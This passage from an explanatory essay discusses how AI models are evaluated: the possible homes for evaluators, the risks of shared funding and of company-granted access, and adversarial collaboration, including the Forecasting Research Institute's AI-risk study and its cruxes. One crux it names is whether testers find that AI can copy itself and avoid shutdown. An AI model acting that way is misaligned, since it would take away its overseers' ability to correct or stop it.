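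Manheim accepts most of these faults but still thinks it would be foolish to stop evaluating, because policymakers would otherwise often decide with no evidence at all, and the first data point is the most valuable. An evaluation is useful only if readers know exactly what the evaluators did and what the result implies. Somebody must also be prepared to act on the result, because one that couldn't change anyone's decision has no value in the formal sense.

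Manheim also points out that some trade-offs will remain no matter how good the practice becomes, such as the one between keeping tests secret and letting the public check them.

The two arguments are compatible. A rough test can justify a cheap, reversible step, such as more testing or closer monitoring, even if it is too weak to justify halting a product or declaring it safe. But a ministry that trusts the scores from a benchmark whose questions have leaked may make a worse decision than one that never saw the scores.

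The funder's text is also more than a year and a half old. Outsiders have gained better access since then, as METR's work this year shows, but models have become too capable for existing tests faster than evaluators can replace those tests.

### Possible homes for the work

| Home | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Strong on methods, often behind on models | Slow | Strong, unless companies fund the research | High among scientists and journals |
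| Government institute | Good if it can pay enough, and can handle secrets | Medium | Free of companies, exposed to ministers | High where people trust the government |
| Non-profit | Close to the companies' own | Fast | Relies on donors, and on companies for access | Depends on its record |
| AI company | The best, with full access | Fastest | Weak | Low when it judges its own products |
| International panel | Broad | Slowest | Hard for any one government to control | Potentially the highest |

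The model for an international panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors use set terms for likelihood and confidence, much as American intelligence analysts do. Governments approve its main summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown, but the panel's last full round of reports took about eight years.

The International AI Safety Report is much faster but still struggles to keep up with AI progress. In October 2025 its leaders published an early update and an article explaining why. The article's headline, listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, was that AI was advancing far faster than their annual report could track. At the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, METR's time horizon would grow about tenfold between yearly editions. A panel is therefore better suited to settling what the evidence shows on questions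 whose answers change slowly, such as which kinds of test predict performance in real work, than to judging the latest model.

Companies do useful evaluation work, some of it embarrassing to them, such as OpenAI's study of its own model's poor work on safety research. But they shouldn't be the final judges of their own products. Non-profits and government institutes are best placed to test new models quickly, and having both means that neither donors nor ministers control all the testing.

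Auditing academic papers needs no access to secret models, so a university group could do it, and journals would probably listen. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers over 52 months, or about 4,300 a year. Having three people spend an hour each on every paper would take about eight full-time staff. One person could cover a random tenth of the papers, enough to track whether practice was improving.

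### What could go wrong with the assessors

When many people trust the same assessor, its mistakes can spread widely. METR's time-horizon chart has been unusually influential, and Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Naam adds that several other well-known forecasts rest on the same data. Three alarming forecasts may therefore all depend on the same measurements.

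The best protection is to let other people redo the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Some of the early growth on METR's chart was therefore less impressive than it looked, because going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

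Outsiders can't do the same for METR's report on Anthropic, because the most informative evidence isn't public. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what it contained. Infobae reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

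The assessors also share funders and staff, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder, also paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, and its staff helped choose some of the participants. Ajeya Cotra worked at Coefficient Giving before joining METR. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, is now at METR. These ties don't show that any result is wrong, and in a small field the people who can do this work will often know one another.

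Depending on one funder also carries a practical risk. Coefficient Giving had planned grants of $8–10 million through its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools. In February 2026 it added a note to the request, saying that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than it had announced.

Staying independent of the companies costs METR money, because it needs people who understand frontier research. Its founder, Barnes, says METR competes directly with the companies for staff.

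An assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic still gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal data. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a less confident company might have reacted differently.

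Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can also lose their access easily. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic has separately committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company. A commitment like this is better than an invitation, but the company can still withdraw it unless the law requires the access.

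Governments could require access, but then politicians might try to influence the results. Official analysts can be badly wrong on a politically charged question, as they were in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. When CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US commerce secretary presented it as proof that American AI was far ahead. The measurements may well have been sound, but readers in other countries had reason to look for a second opinion. In October 2025 Transformer was still arguing that Congress should formally authorise CAISI. An administration can easily change the purpose of a body that has no law behind it.

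Rival assessors would help with all of these problems if they had different funders and published their data. Assessors should also publish their internal disagreements. Scripps News reports that METR's team disagreed in places about Anthropic, and Brinsa describes the headline finding as the judgement of most of the staff who worked on it. Printing each person's estimate would be more useful, because readers could then tell a near-consensus from a narrow majority.

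Assessors could also include forecasts in their reports. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. If METR had given a probability and defined the outcome, anyone could score the forecast in November 2027.

### How adversarial collaboration works

Rival assessors will sometimes reach opposite conclusions, and the usual result is a long exchange of articles in which each side attacks the other's methods. Adversarial collaboration, one of the activities on Sastry's list, is an alternative. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave it its name, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, and it usually goes roughly like this:

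1. Each side writes down what it believes, with probabilities, and summarises the other side's view until the other side accepts the summary.
2. They look for a test on which they expect different results.
3. They agree on the method, the analysis and what each result would mean before anyone collects data.
4. A neutral person moderates, and ideally runs the test.
5. They publish together, and each side says how far it has changed its mind.

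*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes, 2025) is an example from psychology. Researchers disagreed about whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group are worse at changing their beliefs in response to evidence. They planned two studies together, registered them in advance and tested 6,181 Americans. The differences were very small, which counts against strong claims about either conservatives or extremists.

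The third step would have helped in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking". A critic who had to approve the puzzles in advance would probably have noticed that some had no solution, and the two sides could have tested both answer formats from the start.

### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much harder question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

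The 22 participants were split evenly between sceptics and the "concerned". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned group were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by others in the effective altruism movement. Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

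Neither group's views changed much. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of the concerned group's change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

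The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. A crux can narrow a disagreement only under certain conditions. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%. The possible crux is whether a trusted tester will find some dangerous ability in AI by 2030.

| | Chance of a finding | Risk if there is one | Risk if there isn't |
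|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 60% | 26% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between them is now 19 points. A finding would widen it to 20.5, and no finding would narrow it to 10.5. Using the average of their two chances, 35%, the expected gap is

0.35 × 20.5 + 0.65 × 10.5 = 14

so the question should close about 5 of the 19 points. This works only because the two people expect different answers. If they gave a finding the same chance, the expected gap would still be 19, since each person's possible future estimates have to average out to the present one.

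The best real question the participants found was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by much less, from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. The question also depends on both sides trusting the assessor.

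Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy are often debated, but they turned out to be poor cruxes. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Better benchmarks may therefore do little to settle arguments about extinction, however useful they are for other purposes.

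The groups disagreed mainly about timing and about how the world works. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They gave similar estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

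Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that they had not simply misunderstood each other. But 22 people are a small sample, the sceptics put in far more time, and a different set of worried experts might have been easier or harder to persuade. The institute also suspects that better cruxes exist. Most of its questions will have answers in 2030, which will show which group forecast the short term better.

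The result is discouraging for disputes about the distant future, which no experiment can settle soon. The method is better suited to disputes about what AI can do now, because researchers can test them within months. METR and Naam, for example, disagree about how well time horizons describe real work. They could choose a sample of tasks from a company's records, agree on what counts as success and how to time an experienced employee, and each predict the horizon at 50% and 80% reliability. A third party could then run the agents and publish the results alongside both predictions.
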